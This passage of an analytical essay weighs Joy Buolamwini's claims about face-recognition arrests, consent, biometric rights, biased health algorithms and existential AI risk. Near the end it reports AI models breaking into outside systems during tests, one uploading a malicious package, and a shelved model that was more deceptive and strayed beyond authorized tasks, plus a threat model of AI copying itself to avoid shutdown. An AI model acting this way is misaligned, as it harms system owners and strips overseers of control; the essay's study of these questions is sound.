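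The race of the people arrested is weaker evidence of biased software than it seems. NIST found higher false match rates for Black people, so one would expect this pattern. But two of Buolamwini's four cases come from Detroit, a mostly Black city, where the number of Black suspects would be high whatever software the police used. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that false matches depend on whose photos are in the collection, as they did in NIST's tests. The cases are consistent with her first explanation, but they cannot show how much of the pattern it accounts for.

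Poor pictures make face recognition less accurate for everyone. In NIST's tests, the best algorithm for matching mug shots missed a true match about once in 500 attempts. When it compared visa photographs with pictures from a kiosk, it missed about one in 30, and security camera pictures are usually worse than those from a kiosk. If the software always returns candidates, a missed match leaves police with only wrong ones. Some police have used even worse material. One detective thought a suspect in a blurry video looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he searched with a photograph of Harrelson.

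The evidence for overreliance is stronger. Parks's fingerprints, Lipps's bank records and Williams's alibi could each have prevented an arrest, and checking them required no knowledge of how the software worked. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested a man, who was held for 12 hours, after a surveillance system flagged him as a "100 percent match" for a trespasser, as Wilkins reports in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*. Such a score measures the similarity the software computes between two pictures, which is not necessarily the probability that they show the same person.

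One critic of research on bias has argued that a simple rule requiring confirmation would solve most of the problem. The Federation doubts it, because people struggle with the same difficult faces as the software and are worse at recognizing faces of other races. New York police rules allow a match to be used only as a lead, but officers still arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a lineup, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Both sides have a point, since they mean different things by confirmation. A second person looking at the same face adds little, but a phone record or a fingerprint is more useful because any error in it would have a different cause.

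### What the number of cases can show

The 15 known cases show how these wrongful arrests happen, but not how often, because nobody outside the police knows how many searches there were. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in the first five years they used it. Dividing 15 by 2,878 would not give an error rate, because the 15 cases come from the whole country and from different years. They also include only people who learned that a face search had led to their arrest and made it public. For example, if only one wrongful arrest in ten became known, the true number would be 150.

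Police have also reported successes with face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police reported 100 arrests from using it with mounted street cameras, including that of a man suspected of kidnapping. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In 2023, the FBI and a child-protection center identified or arrested 68 suspected traffickers. These figures make it hard to call the technology useless, but like the list of wrongful arrests, they are incomplete. They leave out the searches that failed or misled police, and they do not show how many of the people police would have found anyway. An arrest is also not a conviction. The Federation suggests that police publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests and how many turn out to be wrong, which would settle much of the argument.

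Rite Aid's use of face recognition is a rare case in which a regulator examined a whole deployment. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used the technology in hundreds of stores to spot people it had previously suspected of shoplifting. False matches led employees to follow customers, search them or call the police, and in one case to search an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023, three weeks after Buolamwini's interview, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

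The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid supports both of Buolamwini's explanations. The FTC alleged that false alerts were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian communities, and that the company had not taught its staff that the system could be wrong. It also alleged that Rite Aid had installed the system mainly in areas that were disproportionately non-white. Residents of those areas would have faced more false alerts even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone. Rite Aid settled these allegations without a trial. There is no reliable error rate because, according to the FTC, the company never kept track of false alerts.

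### Consent at the tax service and the airport

Police do not ask people before searching for their faces. West Fargo's software found Lipps through a photograph on social media. Buolamwini wanted companies and agencies to ask first. In the clip of her 2019 testimony that Mosley played, she complained that Facebook had built its face recognition "without our permission" from photographs that people had tagged. She said the United States could immediately require companies to get consent, as the European Union did. Illinois had required this of private companies since 2008, but Congress had not.

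On *Fresh Air*, Buolamwini argued that asking for consent is not enough. Her example of "coercive consent" was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Its website called the face check optional unless the visitor was creating a new account. New users had to sign up with a private company, and although they could refuse at any step, they would then not get an account. The company's terms said that nobody had to use it, that users gave up their right to join a class-action lawsuit, and that it could not guarantee that the technology would work.

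This was a fair description of the IRS's original plan, but it was out of date by the time of the interview. In February 2022, after public criticism, the IRS announced that people could open an account through a live video interview instead, without giving any biometric data. The private company still ran the interviews, so her objection to its role and terms still applied more strongly than her objection to the face scan. How freely people could choose also depended on practical matters, such as the wait for an interview.

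The website of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airport passengers, described its face scans as opt-in, but Buolamwini said that officers at the airports she used simply told people to step up and look at the camera. An opt-out system scans travelers who say nothing, while an opt-in system scans only those who agree. Most people in a security line follow instructions, so the default largely determines how many faces the agency scans.

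Her description shows that some officers did not follow the policy, but one frequent flyer's experience cannot show how many. A proper test would send observers to many checkpoints to record how often officers ask, how many travelers know they can refuse, and what happens to those who refuse. Their treatment matters because a traveler who expects a delay or an argument is not choosing freely, even if the sign is accurate.

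The rules are different at the border. The Federation of American Scientists writes that US citizens entering the country may opt in to a face scan, and that the government deletes their pictures after 12 hours. Non-citizens must be scanned, and the government keeps their pictures for 75 years. The criticism that consent is coerced therefore doesn't fit scans of non-citizens, because the government doesn't claim to have their consent.

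### What became of the protections she asked for

Buolamwini told Mosley that she had challenged Biden to make the United States a leader on "biometric rights," meaning people's rights over their own faces and voices. As examples of what she wanted to prevent, she said criminals had cloned people's voices to convince relatives that a loved one was in danger, and an advertiser had used a fake Tom Hanks to promote a product he had never heard of. She was encouraged that Biden's executive order included protection from algorithmic discrimination and a human alternative to automated systems. But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

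State and local governments have done more to limit police face recognition searches. Maryland allows them only for certain serious crimes and requires police to tell the defense about them, which should bring more wrongful arrests to light. Montana and Utah require a warrant. San Francisco and Boston have banned police use, and at least 20 jurisdictions have bans, according to Dillon's lawsuit, as reported by News From The States. In New Jersey, where police arrested Parks, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports. Members of Congress have proposed a national moratorium on government use.

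The European Union's AI Act, which was in its final stages when Buolamwini praised it on air, has since become law. Since February 2025, it has banned indiscriminately collecting face pictures from the internet to build recognition databases. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. That ban took effect on December 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

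The United States took a similar step with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Neither ban covers the cloned voice or the fake Tom Hanks. Fraud and extortion were already illegal, so the right Buolamwini asked for would have to protect the voice or face itself, even when nobody loses money. Tennessee came closer to this in 2024, when it extended its property right in a person's name and likeness to the voice, including imitations of it.

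## Present harms and existential risk

Near the end of the interview, Mosley asked Buolamwini whether she shared the fear that robots will take over the world and that AI will destroy humanity. Buolamwini answered that AI systems "can kill us slowly already." She also worried about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding, and about self-driving cars that fail to detect someone on the road. None of these harms requires superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

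Buolamwini did not say on Fresh Air whether she thought AI could destroy humanity. In the web version that WHYY published, NPR's editors put a heading above her answer claiming that "catastrophizing" about the future neglects the harm AI can do now. She had not said that on air, and people who fear that AI could cause human extinction could agree with everything she did say.

*MIT Technology Review* published an excerpt from Buolamwini's book in October 2023 as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*. In it, she says she does not believe superintelligent AI poses an existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. She argues that systems with demonstrated harms are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real," and that putting hypothetical harms first draws money and legislators' attention away from existing ones.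 She adds that companies that say they fear extinction could prove it by not releasing the tools they fear. When she thinks of x-risk, she writes, she thinks of people who are "excoded," her word for those whom AI systems harm or put at risk of harm.

### Structural violence and health care

Buolamwini took the idea of killing slowly from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used the term "structural violence" for harm done when institutions keep people from meeting basic needs. His example in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969) was tuberculosis. A death from the disease in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, so he did not count it as violence. He did count a death from it today, even if nobody intended it, because medicine could have prevented it.

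By this standard, an AI system contributes to structural violence if it keeps people from something they need and its owners could have avoided that. In the excerpt, Buolamwini lists examples from hospital triage, organ transplants, loans, hiring and housing, and writes that all of them are real, but she names no cases. The best-documented case is in health care.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that cost as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. At the score that qualified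 patients automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Without this disparity, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified, instead of 17.7%.

This is a good example of the coded gaze because the problem came from the designers' choice of what to predict, not from a shortage of Black patients in the data. It was also avoidable, since the disparity fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the developer to predict health as well as cost. But they measured illness and enrollment, not deaths, so the study shows that the software misdirected care but not how many people died as a result.

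The transplant example also has a documented basis. For years, American laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that raised the result for Black patients, in one common version by 15.9%. Patients could generally start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once their estimate fell to 20. With that version, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 20.9 and had to become sicker to start accumulating time. In 2022, the US transplant network barred the adjustment, and it later required hospitals to correct Black patients' waiting times. However, the formula was a short equation that few people would call AI. Because kidneys are scarce, one that a patient misses usually goes to somebody else, so the formula probably affected which patients died waiting more than it affected the number of deaths.

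In WIRED's *AI Horizons* (2023), a panel released nine days after the broadcast, Buolamwini said that plaintiffs suing UnitedHealthcare had accused its algorithm of being inaccurate on about 90% of claims. The plaintiffs allege something narrower in their complaint, that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. But if so few people appeal, most patients who were wrongly denied would never get their care. The company denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage.

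### Driverless cars

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was not watching the road.

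Buolamwini's example also suggests that such failures may depend on skin color. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard detectors were about five percentage points less accurate on darker-skinned pedestrians in street images. *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors and reported a gap of 7.5 points by skin tone and almost 20 points between adults and children. A revised version of the paper emphasized age. Both teams tested research software on camera images. Commercial driverless cars can combine cameras with radar and lasers, which depend much less on how dark a person looks.

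Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, found in its own analysis that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That figure is an average over everyone, and Gender Shades showed that an average can hide a group for whom a product works badly.

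In this case, though, the improvement is so large that it limits how badly any large group could have fared. An earlier analysis by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), over 56.7 million miles, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, Waymo's cars injured about 8. Any group that made up more than 8 of the 100 must therefore have become safer, even if all the remaining victims belonged to it. This assumes that both kinds of driver meet the same mix of pedestrians, and it applies only to Waymo's cars. The evidence suggests that they have probably made dark-skinned pedestrians safer, whether or not some gap in detection remains.

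### Comparing a real harm with a possible one

Buolamwini is right that AI already does serious harm, but that does not show this harm is more dangerous than a possible catastrophe. "Dangerous" usually covers both how likely something is and how bad it would be. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price makes this point in criticizing a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday." He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

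The simplest version of this comparison multiplies the probability p of a disaster by the number of deaths D it would cause:

expected deaths = p × D.

With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, and a 5% chance means 400 million. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

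An obvious objection is that anyone could then demand unlimited attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that it takes expertise to tell which warnings deserve attention, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. But the researchers' 5% is an opinion about something that has never happened, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients. Where to spend the next dollar also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not just on expected deaths. Buolamwini's argument is better on this point than on danger, because the hospital program had a known fault and a repair that worked, while nobody can yet show how much a given piece of research lowers the chance of extinction.

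Price thinks responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and he calls the recent polarization an unnecessary distraction.

### The case for extinction warnings and Gebru's case against them

Buolamwini describes the feared systems as "sentient," but the researchers' case does not depend on machines having feelings. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that companies are building AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and that nobody knows how to make those goals reliably match what people want. A capable system with the wrong goal might gain people's trust, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to other machines to avoid being shut down. People might then permanently lose control of it. The paper also warns that AI could worsen social injustice, so it does not treat present harms as a rival concern.

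Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on Gender Shades, thinks such warnings are overblown. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argued that the heads of AI companies market "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent. She said they then lobby to police themselves so that they will not be liable under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days before her interview, President Trump and leading executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026).

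The voluntary standards fit Gebru's account of what the companies want. But a company can exploit a justified fear, so its motives don't show that the risk is small. And not everyone who warns of extinction wants the industry to regulate itself. Bengio and colleagues ask governments to hold developers legally responsible for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, which is close to what Gebru wants.

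A series of break-ins in 2026 gave both sides evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

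Gebru could reasonably call these systems faulty and unreliable, and people had made the configuration mistake. But the models were also capable enough to break into real systems, and they continued despite having reason to stop. The incident is a small version of what Bengio and colleagues fear. It makes loss of control less hypothetical than it was when Buolamwini wrote her book, though it is not evidence that AI will cause extinction. It also harmed the owners of those systems, so the two kinds of risk are less distinct than either side's slogans suggest.

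### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

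The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Capability ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise could be chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

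One result gives some support to the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

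Her caution is appropriate, since reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following years of news coverage. The experiments also did not measure money or legislative attention, which were the subject of Buolamwini's claim. People can rate every risk highly, but a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has fewer days for others. Public concern about biased software could therefore stay the same while Congress spent less time on it.

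She had reason for the worry in 2023. The White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk, and Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. But Biden's executive order addressed both kinds of harm. It included protections against algorithmic discrimination and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Both parts lost their force when Trump revoked the order.

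On the podcast Design Matters, Buolamwini warned about a 2025 proposal in Congress to pause state regulation of AI for a decade. The proposal could have blocked state laws on both biased hiring software and catastrophic risks. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1.

Present harms also remain a political issue. In *AI May Threaten Humanity One Day*, Mollenkamp and Amistoso (2026) reported that the environmental impact of data centers was becoming a pivotal issue in the midterm elections while leaders were debating the existential threat. In a poll they cite, about 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

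These examples make a simple trade-off between the two causes less plausible, but they don't rule out one drawing some attention or funding away from the other. A better test would be to count hearings, bills and research grants on each subject before and after extinction became a popular topic in 2023.

### Whether the companies hold back their tools

A month before the broadcast, in Center for Humane Technology's *No One is Immune to AI Harms with Dr. Joy Buolamwini* (2023), Buolamwini accused some technology companies of hypocrisy about bias. She similarly challenges companies that warn of extinction to stop releasing what they say they fear, and in 2026 some of them partly stopped.

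OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

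Anthropic went further at the end of November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved.

These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, which is some evidence that their fears are sincere. They are still much less than Buolamwini asked for, because both companies continue to develop more powerful systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

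The companies could reply that if one of them stopped, less careful competitors would take its place. That may be true, but it is also a convenient argument for any company that wants to continue. It is a better reason to make rules that bind all of them than to trust any one company to restrain itself.

### Autonomous weapons

Buolamwini opposes lethal autonomous weapons whether or not AI threatens human extinction. In the book, she supports the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, and notes that the campaign can oppose such weapons without predicting that sentient machines will destroy humankind. She called for a ban again on the WIRED panel and argued that killing becomes easier as it becomes more abstract.

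On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write a text. The governments did not agree to the ban Buolamwini wants, and they left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

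A ban on fully autonomous weapons might not cover the example Buolamwini gave WIRED, of militaries that use AI to select targets although they know civilians will die. If an officer approves each strike, the weapon is not fully autonomous. That approval may be a weak safeguard, because people tend to trust a machine's suggestion too much, as the detectives did in the wrongful arrests.

### The meaning of x-risk

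When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked Buolamwini directly about superintelligent AI as an existential risk, she said that the x-risk she worried about was "the x-risk of being excoded." This is an effective way to draw attention to people whom AI is already harming, but it gives "x-risk" a second meaning and does not address whether AI could destroy humanity. Losing an apartment because of a tenant-screening program is a serious harm, but it is not an existential risk in the original sense.

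Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher on the WIRED panel, connected the two meanings by saying that people imagine a sudden moment when everyone dies and overlook the path that leads there. She said AI-guided weapons are already killing people on that path. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, and an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock causes a collapse. If the accumulative version is right, reducing present harms would also reduce existential risk. But a long list of separate injustices is not enough to support that version, which requires evidence that the harms build on each other.

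Buolamwini's later interviews show no sign that she has changed her mind. On Design Matters, she emphasized that even perfectly accurate face recognition could support a surveillance state. According to the description of *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast I've Got Questions with Sinead Bovell, she still warns that AI could "kill us slowly," through long-term harm rather than "one dramatic event."
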